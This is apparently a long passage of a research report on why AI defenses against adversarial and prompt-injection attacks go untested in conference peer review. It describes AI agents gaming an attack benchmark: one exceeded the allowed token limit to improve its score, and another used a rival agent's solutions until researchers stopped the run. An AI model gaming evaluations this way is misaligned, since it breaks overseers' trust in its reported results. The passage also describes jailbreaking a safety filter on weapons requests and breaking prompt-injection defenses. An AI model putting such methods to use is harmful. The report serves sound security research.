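Averaging obscures a rise in the banking tasks, although the numbers there are small. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the assistant ignored the injections even without a defense. LaunchSafe also suspects that the polite disguise made the assistant itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. LaunchSafe tested only eight user tasks of each type and didn't try a gradient attack or one that uses only permitted actions. It calls the result preliminary, and it has a commercial interest in the question because it builds security tools on the same approach.

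Progent also interfered with legitimate work. Under the standard attack, the assistant completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and Progent required about fifteen times as many model calls.

Controls on an assistant's actions can't stop every attack. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, since writing a summary is what the user asked for. Other tasks require the assistant to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email proposes one. Asking the user to approve each action helps, but people get tired of checking.

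In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only defense that held was a simple filter on the model's answers. The security company Swept AI put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The filter blocked any answer that contained text from those instructions, and no secrets leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

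This perfect score comes largely from how the test was designed. Swept AI detected leaks by searching for the same kinds of exact text that the filter blocked. A secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, as the paper acknowledges. The filter is still useful because it stops verbatim leaks no matter what the attacker persuades the model to do, but it works only for secrets that the developer can list in advance.

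### What share of defenses fail?

The share of defenses that researchers have broken depends almost entirely on which defenses are counted.

| Broken | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 30 published image defenses | 1,652 papers that may propose one | About 2% |
| 7 defenses, one of them partly | 9 uncertified white-box defenses at ICLR 2018 | 78% |
| 13 defenses | 13 chosen by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 | 100% |
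| 12 language-model defenses | 12 chosen by Nasr and colleagues in 2025 | 100% |

The first row gives the closest available estimate for all published image defenses, but it is almost certainly far below the share an expert could break, because outside attackers have probably never tested most of them. The count of just over thirty also dates from early 2025. No comparable list of language-model defenses exists, so the same share can't be calculated for them.

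The shares in the other rows are probably too high for defenses in general, because the attackers chose which defenses to test. If the two certified defenses that the ICLR 2018 study left out count as unbroken, its share falls from seven in nine to seven in eleven.

Unpublished failed attacks can also inflate the break rate. If a team attacks twenty defenses, breaks eight and writes about only those eight, readers see a 100% success rate. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by reporting on every defense they had selected. If they had drawn their thirteen defenses at random, breaking all of them would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of the defenses in the pool were breakable.

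Tramèr's team chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, however, so they were not a random sample. The team also had access to the code for all thirteen. None was a standard version of adversarial training, although Carlini and colleagues say researchers have published dozens of variants of it. Counting each variant's paper separately could give a very different failure rate from counting adversarial training once, as a single idea.

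RobustBench probably has the opposite bias, since researchers tend to submit models they expect to rank well. Of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, 86 keep at least 40% accuracy under the strongest known attack. The field looks different when adversarial training dominates the sample, but this count doesn't mean that 86 papers made accurate claims.

Attackers also need code that runs. When Carlini and colleagues tried to run the 211 defenses they had selected for *AutoAdvExBench*, they got the code from only 46 papers to work. They gave up on most of the others after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The team had also removed near-duplicates and papers without code, so the drop from 1,652 candidate papers to 46 doesn't measure how many defenses are reproducible. They stress that a paper isn't wrong just because its code fails to run. Still, a defense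 takes more work to attack when its code doesn't run, so one with neglected code may stay unbroken longer than an equally weak one with good code.

To get a reliable failure rate, researchers would have to draw defenses at random from a fixed list, put similar effort into attacking each one, and publish even the attacks that failed. They would also need to repair old code or report how many defenses they couldn't test. At the pace of the 2020 study, attacking fifty defenses would take four researchers almost eight months.

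## What reviewers can test in the time they have

Attackers choose which published defenses to test and leave most of them alone, while a conference sends nearly every submitted defense to several reviewers. If reviewers attacked the defenses they were assigned, many weak ones would never reach the proceedings. But reviewers have only a few weeks to split between several papers and their own jobs, and many have never attacked a defense.

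### Review calendars

ICLR gave its 2026 reviewers 22 days to write their reviews, from October 10 to November 1, 2025. ICML and NeurIPS allowed about four weeks in 2026. The table gives the planned dates.

| Conference | Papers due | Reviewing | Discussion with authors | Decisions | Deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | September 24, 2025 | October 10 – November 1 (22 days) | November 11 – December 3 (22 days) | January 22, 2026 | 120 days |
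| ICML 2026 | January 28, 2026 | February 12 – March 12 (28 days) | March 24 – April 7 (14 days) | April 30, 2026 | 92 days |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Early May 2026 | May 29 – June 25 (27 days) | July 22 – August 3 (12 days) | September 24, 2026 | About 140 days |
| ICLR 2027 | September 25, 2026 | Ends before November 5 | November 5 – 18 (13 days) | December 16, 2026 | 82 days |

ICLR has cut 38 days from its process for 2027, but reviewers lose at most 16 days of testing time, 7 before authors see their reviews and 9 during the discussion with authors. The rest of the cut comes after the discussion ends, when nobody is likely to be running attacks.

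Faster decisions also make defenses appear to last longer when their lifespan is measured from acceptance. The 2018 attack on the ICLR defenses came 97 days after the submission deadline and three days after the decisions. On the 2027 calendar, the decisions would have come 15 days before the same attack, so the defenses would have appeared to last five times as long even though the attackers worked at the same speed.

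Few reviewers can spend the whole review window on one paper. ICLR (2026) received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, an average of 4.2 each. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer in 2026 and granted no reduced loads. Both loads allow about five days per paper, but reviewers are volunteers, so they spend far less than five full days on each one.

Partway through the ICLR 2026 discussion, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to what it was before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair (the senior researcher in charge of it). If a reviewer had lowered a score after seeing a new attack, the reset erased that change, and the new area chair had to work out from the comments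 what would have happened if the discussion had continued.

Security conferences can give authors more time after the reviews. At USENIX, the reply and shepherding periods together can last eight days longer than the ICLR 2027 discussion. But a shepherd can approve only small changes, which are not enough when a new attack refutes the main result. A major revision, which AsiaCCS still offers, suits that case better.

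### What reviewers can ask for

ICLR lets reviewers request new experiments if they are limited in scope and help validate results already in the paper. Testing the same defense against a stronger attack seems to qualify, since it adds no new method or dataset and only checks a number already reported. Rules on concurrent work limit which recent attacks reviewers can insist on.

NeurIPS is more cautious, reminding reviewers that authors may not have the computing power for large experiments at short notice. It also tells area chairs to direct authors toward serious gaps, such as a missing comparison, and away from "unreasonable requests for additional experiments". An area chair who knows the history of defenses would probably consider a missing adaptive attack a serious gap, but one who doesn't might see the request for it as unreasonable.

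The NeurIPS scoring guide allows the same disagreement. It lists "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that a borderline paper's merits can outweigh, and "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject. This distinction is sensible for many kinds of paper, but when a defense has no mathematical proof, its evaluation is almost the only evidence that it works.

When authors run an attack that a reviewer requested, ICLR and NeurIPS handle the result differently. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion and gives them a tenth page for new results, although reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from the original. NeurIPS gives authors five days to write a first response and another week to discuss it. They can report new results in text but can't upload a revised paper, and reviewers must base their recommendation on the original submission.

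Suppose a NeurIPS reviewer asks for a longer attack, and that attack lowers robust accuracy from 60% to 20%. The reviewers learn this from a comment, while the paper still reports 60%. If NeurIPS accepts the paper anyway, it expects the authors to update the final version. It also publishes the reviews and discussion, so a careful reader could find the lower figure even if the authors gave it little prominence.

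In all these cases the authors run the attack, and they have the same reasons to stop early as they had before submission. A reviewer who wants an independent result needs the code. ICLR and NeurIPS encourage but don't require authors to submit it, while USENIX requires either the code or an explanation. A NeurIPS reviewer can ask for missing code, which the authors may send to the area chair through an anonymous link.

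Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS requires reviewers to look at the code or read the appendices, where authors often put experimental details such as the number of steps in an attack. The ensemble-diversity defense looked robust because the attack used to test it ran for too few steps.

Reviewers who run the code have extra work, because NeurIPS does not vet it and recommends using an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine. Reviewers must keep the code confidential and use it only for the review. If they break the defense, they can tell the other reviewers and the area chair, but they can't use the code or the results in their own paper until the authors have made them public and given permission. An anonymous reviewer therefore gets little credit for an attack that an outsider could publish.

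ICLR and NeurIPS can reject a reviewer's own papers if the reviewer submits placeholder reviews and ignores warnings. They can also withhold the reviews of those papers if the reviewer is late. But a reviewer can meet both conferences' requirements by reading a defense carefully and writing a thoughtful page, without ever running an attack.

Anonymity may also make it harder for reviewers to learn that someone has already broken the defense. An attack paper names its target, so searching for attacks can lead to the preprint and its authors. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from searching for the authors' identities. ICML accepts that an ordinary literature search may turn up the preprint, but it asks reviewers to read the paper before searching. Neither rule prohibits searching for attacks, though a cautious reviewer might avoid it.

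### A break in two and a half hours

An expert can sometimes break a defense in far less time than a conference allows for a review. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, released a two-and-a-half-hour screen recording of his work from first opening the code to the final break. He posted the attack in September 2020, before the defense was presented that November at CCS, a large security conference.

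The honeypot defense plants a weakness in an image classifier. During training, the defender teaches the network to mislabel any picture that contains a hidden pattern. An attack that follows the gradient will then tend to find this weakness before any natural one. The defender averages the network's internal activity on pictures with the pattern into a "signature". The defense then rejects any new picture that produces internal activity too similar to the signature.

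The designers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen adversarial picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. They reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks. They reported 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even when the attacker could change the pixels 6.3 times as much as usual.

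Carlini kept to the usual limit of 8/255 and began with a standard attack on detectors, which looks for the change δ that maximizes

*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) − λ · sim(*x* + δ)

Here *L* is the classifier's loss, as in PGD, and sim is the similarity between the picture's internal activity and the signature. λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector compared with fooling the classifier. Carlini found that 5 was too low and 10 too high, and settled on 8. After 100 steps, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

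The designers had used exactly the same formula as Carlini in their own adaptive attack, and he couldn't explain why theirs had failed. This is a serious difficulty for peer review, because even a knowledgeable reviewer could have found the problem only by running the attack. The paper described the right attack and reported that the defense resisted it.

Carlini then improved the attack by separating its two goals. While the classifier still gives the correct label, the attack raises the loss, with each step adjusted so that it doesn't also make the picture easier to detect. Once the label is wrong, every step aims to lower the similarity to the signature. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector almost always rated the adversarial picture as less suspicious than the normal one. When set to reject 10% of normal pictures, the detector caught no adversarial ones.

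The designers had also claimed protection against an attacker who has the model but doesn't know the signature. Carlini pointed out that such an attacker can estimate the signature. If ordinary adversarial examples resemble it, as the defense assumes, the attacker can make some, average the model's internal activity on them, and use the result in place of the signature.

Carlini describes two and a half hours as a normal time for an attack and writes that the attacks in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses took about as long. The longer average for that study presumably also includes choosing the defenses, checking results and writing the paper. At that speed, a reviewer with four papers could attack all of them in ten hours, so the 22-day window at ICLR is long enough for someone with Carlini's experience.

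Most reviewers would need longer than Carlini, because he had been breaking defenses for four years and the designers gave him working code and discussed the defense with him. Reviewers may get code that doesn't run, like much of the code his team tried for *AutoAdvExBench*. Some defenses also require the tester to train a new model before attacking.

Because the attack came before the final version of the paper, the designers had time to stop it by adding randomness and using more of the network's layers. The CCS paper describes this amended defense. Carlini did not test the new version and left open whether a stronger attack would defeat it. An attack during review can therefore keep a known weakness out of the proceedings, but the authors may replace the broken defense with one that nobody else has had time to examine.

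### Too few expert reviewers

Carlini estimated in February 2020 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received 50 to 100 defense papers for their most recent meetings. He thought there were too few qualified reviewers for them, and that a few weak defenses would be accepted because none of their reviewers could spot the flaws.

A conference can publish a defense even if none of the paper's reviewers can tell a good attack from a bad one. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses and assigns four reviewers to each at random, and half of all the reviewers can make that judgment. The chance that a paper gets none of these reviewers is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, so this would happen to about five of the 75 defenses. If the conference accepts them at the overall ICLR 2026 rate of 27.4%, it would publish one or two of the five.

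The result depends heavily on the share of reviewers who can judge an attack, and nobody has measured it.

| Share of reviewers who can judge an attack | Defenses with no such reviewer (of 75) | Defenses with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 25% | 23.7 | 31.6 |
| 10% | 49.2 | 21.9 |

The last column also matters because a single expert may have to persuade three colleagues who find the results convincing. Even an expert may only read the paper, which would not have been enough to assess the honeypot defense.

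Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and software matches papers to reviewers' past work. This should send more defenses to people who know the subject than random assignment would. If an area chair could place one expert on each of the 75 defenses, the conference would need only 18 experts at ICLR's average load of 4.2 papers, so part of the shortage may come from poor matching. But matching by topic doesn't distinguish reviewers who have broken defenses from those who have only proposed them.

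NeurIPS asks reviewers to tell the area chair promptly if they don't feel qualified for a paper, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Its program chairs can also request extra reviews after the authors have responded. These safeguards against a poor match between reviewer and paper rely on reviewers recognizing what they don't know, but the record of failed adaptive attacks suggests that even people who build defenses often can't tell when an attack is too weak.

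Carlini's estimate is almost seven years old, and the conferences have grown since then. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If defenses have kept the same share, 50 to 100 papers would have become roughly 115 to 230.

Submissions to ICLR rose 68%, from 11,603 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026, but its list of reviewers grew by 18%. The conference almost doubled its number of area chairs, from 823 to 1,634, so each had slightly fewer papers to oversee than the year before.

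ICLR has limited submissions for 2027, partly because AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a research paper. Each person may be an author on at most 20 papers, and on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who was a qualified reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

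The second limit will probably save more work than the first, since fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers for 2026. If a paper has qualified authors, ICLR also requires at least one of them to sign up to review three or more papers. Anyone who submits three or more papers must review at least six.

These rules should reduce the load per reviewer, but they don't select for the skills needed to review a defense paper. To qualify at ICLR, a reviewer must have published one paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals in machine learning, language, vision and robotics. The list contains no security conference, so a researcher who had published attacks only at USENIX or the IEEE symposium would not qualify unless ICLR extended the list. ICML requires two papers as a main author, and its list of examples has no security conference either, although ICML notes that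 the list is incomplete.

### Could automated attacks fill the gap?

If experts are scarce, a conference could have software attack every submitted defense. Standard attack programs have existed for years, but they run the same algorithms on each defense and often miss weaknesses that only a different method would expose. Language models can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, which is closer to what an expert does.

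An early example is AI-Guardian, an image defense presented at the IEEE symposium in May 2023. Carlini broke it that July in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote all the attack code from his instructions. The attack showed that a model with AI-Guardian was no more robust than one with no defense. GPT-4 saved Carlini some programming, but he still decided what to try, so this method would help expert reviewers more than it would replace them.

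*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can carry out a complete attack on a defense. Carlini and colleagues assembled 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from an online course in testing robustness. The model gets the code, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 pictures, and must produce adversarial versions of them. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

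No model did best on both sets in the first results, from March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defenses and 54% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Because the exercises are rewritten versions of real defenses, much of the gap between the two sets comes from the state of the original code, where the few lines that matter can be hidden among a thousand others.

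Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps, which shows where the attacks stalled. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got

- 31 to run in a standard form that takes in a picture and returns probabilities;
- 22 to provide a gradient;
- 13 to yield to a one-step attack;
- 11 to yield to PGD.

In 20 of the 40 failures, the model never started testing robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a Google programming library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Newly submitted defenses should cause fewer of these errors. But the models also often failed to recognize masked gradients, which would be just as much of a problem with new code.

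The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At those prices, a conference could have attacked 75 submissions for less than $300. That excludes getting the code to work, which would have cost much more and which Carlini's team had already done by hand for every defense in the benchmark.

Scores improved quickly. In the final paper, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises. Combining several models raised these rates to 37% and 87%. These models are now far behind the best available, so the scores are a poor guide to how well an automated attacker would do at the end of 2026.

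More recently, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) went beyond applying known attacks and used AI agents to design new attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and their results. They repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, and used the score to decide what to change.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that other systems can use to filter harmful messages. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request so that the filter labels it safe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed the attack methods on a single request, and Panfilov's team then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm.

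The other target was the larger version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. This time the agents developed their methods without seeing the target, by trying to make three unrelated models produce a sequence of random tokens. The best methods then succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection tests, while the best existing automated method succeeded on 82% even after extensive tuning. Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign in October 2025, but this attack took no expertise in that particular defense.

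Panfilov and colleagues argue that authors should have to show that a new defense withstands this kind of automated attack before anyone takes its claims seriously. They call this a minimum because the agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods and rarely produced new ideas. The agents also relied on the library of earlier attacks. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one method and internet access, its final loss was almost 18 times as high, and a higher loss means a weaker attack.

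The approach also requires the model's weights, so it can't test a defense that runs only on a company's servers. And the agents sometimes cheated. In one run, Claude made the added text longer than the limit allowed and searched for lucky random starting points, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out tests. GPT-5.5 found a competing agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them, and the researchers had to stop the run. A reviewer using such an agent would have to check that any successful attack stayed within the threat model.

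Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted papers or code to any language model it hasn't approved. In 2026 it planned an experiment that would let reviewers use an approved model on some of their papers, but they still could not have used their own agents to attack an unpublished defense. The rule doesn't stop authors from testing their own defenses this way, and a conference could also run the attacks itself. The conference's agent would then be reading text from people with an interest in the result. NeurIPS already prohibits authors from hiding prompt injections in their papers, and it would need to extend that ban to code.

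### What a failed attack would prove

A successful automated attack on an image defense is easy to verify, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on *AutoAdvExBench* doesn't conclusively break the original defense, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Researchers who submit a defense could settle that question quickly by running the same attack on their own version.

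A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose a conference receives 100 defenses, 80 of them weak, and runs a tool that breaks 37% of the weak ones. The tool breaks about 30, and 50 of the remaining 70 are still weak, so the chance that a surviving defense is weak falls only from 80% to about 71%. If the tool broke 90% of weak defenses, only 8 of the 28 survivors would be weak, or about 29%, and a failed attack would be useful evidence that a defense works.

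The 37% in this example comes from the combined score on *AutoAdvExBench*. That score probably understates how often the tool would break a weak defense, because some of the 51 real defenses may be sound. The benchmark also defines success strictly. If a model labels 90% of unaltered pictures correctly and is reported to label 60% correctly under attack, an attack that lowers its accuracy to 50% refutes the reported result but counts as a failure.

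Results for language models suggest similar caution. Nasr and colleagues, whose contestants together beat the automated search, warn against relying on weak automated attacks. Scores can also vary widely between tests of the same target. In an earlier version of *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues reported success rates against GPT-OSS-Safeguard of at most 10% for existing attacks and up to 40% for their new ones. A defender who relied on the 10% figure would have underestimated existing attacks by a factor of almost five.

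A conference could first check its attack tool with Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test, which would work for many image defenses. If the tool reliably finds the planted examples but still can't fool the original model, reviewers have better reason to believe the paper's claim.

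## Concurrent-work rules and the attacks a submission may ignore

A reviewer who has no time to attack a defense can still cite a published attack. If the attack is recent, though, the conference may not let the reviewer reject the paper for ignoring it. The main machine-learning conferences have had rules on concurrent work, meaning work so recent that authors don't have to compare their submission with it. None of these rules treats attacks separately from other papers, so it is unclear how a reviewer may use a new attack that casts doubt on a submitted defense.

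### The rules side by side

ICLR 2026 counted a paper as concurrent if a peer-reviewed venue had published it within two months of the submission deadline. The deadline was September 24, 2025, so the exemption covered anything published on or after July 24. It also covered every paper available only on arXiv, however old. NeurIPS set a March 1 cut-off for its May 2026 deadline and treats preprints like published papers. ICML exempts work made public less than two months before its deadline.

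The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language processing, sets its concurrent-work window at three months. Its review service, ACL Rolling Review, takes submissions in rounds throughout the year, and authors can then take their reviews to a conference.

The security conferences set no such window. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 symposium, requires authors to relate their paper to all the relevant work they know of. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* gives no cut-off date, and neither does that symposium's 2027 call.

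| Venue | Cut-off | Do preprints count? | What authors must still do | Can a missing comparison justify rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | July 24, 2025 | No | Nothing, but ICLR "strongly" encourages citing known work | Not for exempt work |
| ICLR 2027 | None in the author guidelines | Not stated | Cite all related work | Not stated |
| ICML 2026 | About November 28, 2025 | Depends on the subfield's practice | Cite work that significantly influenced the paper | Not stated, but discussing concurrent work is optional |
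| NeurIPS 2026 | March 1, 2026 | Yes | Cite and discuss concurrent work, and compare where feasible | Not for concurrent work |
| ACL Rolling Review | Three months before each deadline | Yes for authors, mostly no for reviewers | Cite relevant refereed work | Only if the claim's validity depends on it |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026 and 2027 | None | Not stated | Explain overlap with their own papers | Left to reviewers |
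| USENIX 2027 | None | Yes, if the authors know of them | Relate the paper to all known related work | Yes, if authors don't explain an overlap |

ICLR's 2026 rule appeared in its guide for reviewers, so its absence from the 2027 author guidelines doesn't mean that ICLR has dropped it.

The rules differ most in how they treat preprints. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, reviewers cannot insist that a submission address a preprint, however old it is. A submission could ignore an attack that had been on arXiv for three years, and that everyone in the field had read, if no peer-reviewed venue had published it. At NeurIPS the same attack would be ordinary prior work, and the area chair would settle any dispute about its date.

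ACL Rolling Review gives authors and reviewers different instructions. Its call for papers applies the three-month limit to all papers, "whether refereed or not". But it tells reviewers to treat a missing reference as a problem only if a venue published the work at least three months before the deadline, and to list a missing preprint as a suggestion. The exemption also carries over when authors revise and resubmit, because they only have to compare their paper with work published three months before their *original* deadline. A defense paper that goes through several rounds can therefore remain exempt from addressing an attack that came out a year earlier.

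Authors can't claim the exemption for work they drew on. NeurIPS treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, so a team that designs a defense in response to a new attack can't call that attack concurrent. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also denies the exemption for recent papers that share an author with the submission.

### One attack at eight deadlines

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that broke twelve language-model defenses, is a good test case. Nasr and colleagues posted it on October 10, 2025, 16 days after ICLR's deadline and the same day ICLR's reviewers started work. Suppose another team has built a new filter against prompt injection, tested it only with static attacks, and is now choosing where to submit it. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) lists the dates for that year's two rounds.

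| Venue | Paper deadline | Age of the attack | Could the venue require the team to address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX 2026, first round | August 26, 2025 | Not yet public | Not at submission |
| ICLR 2026 | September 24, 2025 | Not yet public | No |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026, second round | November 13, 2025 | 34 days | Yes, since no rule exempts it |
| ACL Rolling Review | Any from January 10, 2026 | 3 months or more | Yes under the call, but reviewers should only suggest it while it is a preprint |
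| ICML 2026 | January 28, 2026 | 110 days | Yes, if the subfield normally discusses preprints |
| USENIX 2026, second round | February 5, 2026 | 118 days | Reviewers could raise it under "correctness", a stated criterion |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Early May 2026 | 7 months | Yes |
| ICLR 2027 | September 2026 | 11 months | Under the 2026 rule, only if a peer-reviewed venue published it by July 2026 |

For ICML, the answer is probably yes in practice, because researchers who study adversarial attacks routinely publish and cite preprints. For ICLR 2027, the answer depends on whether and when the study passed peer review. If it was still a preprint in July 2026, the previous year's rule would let a submission ignore it, even though it was one of the best-known papers on the subject.

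ICLR's planned decision date was January 22, 2026, 104 days after the study appeared. It could have accepted the team's filter that day without requiring the paper to mention that four similar filters had failed. The same could happen at USENIX, even though first-round authors had 97 days between the attack and the deadline for final versions, which was plenty of time to add a sentence about it.

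### How much delay the rules add

When an attack breaks a defense, concurrent-work rules can help later defenses with the same weakness last longer, because their authors don't have to test against the new attack. The rules don't change the lifespan of the broken defense, but they can let a conference accept it afterward, even if its paper doesn't mention the break.

Suppose a conference has one deadline a year and attacks appear at random times. With no exemption, an attack counts from the next deadline, which is between 0 and 12 months away, or 6 months on average. With a two-month exemption, an attack that appears in the last two months before a deadline doesn't count until the following year, so the wait is between 2 and 14 months, or 8 on average. The exemption delays one attack in six by a full year and doesn't affect the rest.

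Exempting preprints adds more delay, because the two-month period can't start until a peer-reviewed venue publishes the attack. Publication took about five months for the attack on the ICLR 2018 defenses, six for the one on the ten detectors and four for Qi and colleagues' study. That averages five months, so the total delay under ICLR's 2026 rule would average about seven months.

Carlini and Wagner had posted their detector study more than five months before the ICLR 2018 submission deadline but had not yet presented it. If the 2026 rule had applied, someone submitting a new detector could have ignored this study, which was the most important evidence against detectors. A two-month rule that counts preprints would have required them to address it.

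These figures show when a venue can require authors to address a new attack, though careful authors do so sooner. No study appears to have measured how much the rules prolong belief in weak defenses. Researchers could start with ICLR's public reviews, looking for reviewers who cited a recent attack against a defense and checking whether the area chair discounted the objection because of the attack's date.

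The real effect may well be smaller than in the model, because most of the famous breaks, including those of 2020 and October 2025, didn't depend on new methods. A reviewer in October 2025 could have cited guidance from 2019 to ask for an adaptive attack on the team's filter. The exemption covers the latest demonstration that such filters fail, but it doesn't excuse authors from running tests that researchers have recommended for years.

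### Comparison and correctness

The rules on concurrent work make the most sense for rival methods. Suppose a team claims that its filter stops 95% of prompt injections under a stated threat model, and a week after the deadline another group posts a filter that stops 97%. The first filter is no longer the best, but the new result doesn't make the team's claim any less true.

Suppose the other group posts an attack instead. It runs the attack on the team's filter, using code the team released with its preprint, and 90% of the injections get through. If the attack stays within the threat model, the team's claim is false and was already false when the team submitted the paper. The team could not have known about the attack, but that matters only for judging the team's conduct.

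A more common case is an attack that breaks several similar filters but that nobody has run on this one. The claim might still be true, but a static test now looks like much weaker evidence for it, and the reviewer can reasonably ask for a better one. Authors who don't want to run the new attack on their own system could call the test a comparison with concurrent work and claim the exemption, even though it checks a number already in their paper rather than whether a rival defense does better.

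### What reviewers may do under the present wording

ACL comes closest to drawing the distinction explicitly. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* tell reviewers to disregard concurrent papers when judging novelty, unless there is evidence that those papers influenced the submission. But such papers "may affect your perspective on the quality of a submission". ACL also asks reviewers to use what they know about the subject "regardless of where you gained this knowledge", which would include a preprint from the previous week. ACL Rolling Review adds that reviewers must justify in the review any extra comparison they think is necessary for a claim to be valid. A reviewer can therefore cite a new attack against a defense, as long as they explain why it applies.

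Whether an ICLR reviewer can cite an exempt attack as a reason to reject a submission depends on how one reads two passages of the reviewer guide. Under one, a missing comparison with exempt work "cannot be a basis for rejection". Under the other, reviewers are asked to determine whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous. A reviewer therefore cannot reject a defense for omitting a comparison with Nasr et al., but nothing in the guide excludes the objection that the attack shows the reported success rate is wrong. The objection is harder to classify if nobody has run the attack on the submitted defense.

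NeurIPS likewise doesn't let reviewers reject a paper because of how it compares with concurrent work, but they can still reject it because its claims are false. NeurIPS also still expects authors to make feasible comparisons, so a reviewer can at least ask them to run a new attack. ICML scores soundness and originality separately, and the soundness score covers whether evidence supports the central claims. An ICML reviewer could therefore lower the soundness score because of a new attack without changing the originality score.

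So none of the rules forbids using a new attack as evidence that a claim is false. But only ACL addresses using new work this way, and it doesn't mention attacks. An area chair who isn't a security specialist could easily apply the exemption too broadly.

Reviewers at the security conferences aren't bound by a concurrent-work exemption. USENIX judges papers on correctness and has added "scientific rigor" to its criteria for 2027. But it only requires authors to discuss related work they know about, so those who don't follow the attack literature are required to discuss less of it.

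The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a different problem, because its 2027 rules make it hard for authors to report during review that their defense has failed. For 2026, it let authors discuss new results in their reply to reviewers if these helped to clarify open questions. For 2027, it immediately rejects a paper if the reply contains new material that reviewers didn't request. Authors also can't withdraw a paper once they have received the reviews. A team that discovers at this stage that a new attack breaks its defense ordinarily can't tell the reviewers unless one of them asks, and would probably have to write to the program chairs.

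### Why conferences have these rules

Without an exemption for concurrent work, small differences in timing could decide who gets credit. Two groups may work on the same idea for a year, and one may post its paper three weeks before the other submits. The second group's work is just as original, but the group can't run a careful comparison in three weeks. ACL's guidelines call it unreasonable to expect time-consuming experiments on work that recent.

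The volume of papers is another reason for concurrent-work rules. NIST's count of papers on adversarial machine learning works out to roughly 250 a month. A two-month window covers about 500 papers in this field alone, more than authors can be expected to read while finishing their own. If reviewers could require authors to address any of them, authors would also face demands for new experiments during a discussion period of about two weeks.

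New attacks can also be wrong. The first version of the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a serious bug. If a conference rejected every defense that a new preprint claimed to break, it would sometimes reject good ones. This is the best argument for giving less weight to unreviewed attacks, although running an attack's code is a much better check than waiting for a venue to publish the attack.

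Still, these arguments are mostly about fairness to authors. They show that a conference shouldn't penalize a team for not knowing about a recent paper, but they don't justify publishing a security claim that reviewers know is false, since readers may rely on it regardless of when the attack appeared.

### Treating attacks differently

The smallest change would be to state that the exemption applies to novelty and to rankings against other methods, but not to evidence that a claim is false. ACL's wording is already close to this. To prevent too many late requests for extra tests, a conference could adopt ACL Rolling Review's requirement that reviewers explain why the test matters.

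A conference could also base what it asks for on what the attack has shown. If someone has broken the submitted defense itself, the conference could require the authors to respond at any point before the decision, by finding an error in the attack or correcting their claim. If the attack has only broken similar defenses and is too recent for the authors to run, they could narrow the claim to the attacks they did test. The team with the filter would then make the accurate but much weaker claim that it stopped 95% of a particular set of static injections.

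For attacks that appear after the decision, authors could add a dated note to the final version listing known attacks on their defense or on closely related defenses. This would take little work, but someone would have to check that the authors had done it. USENIX's shepherds could check the papers they supervise.

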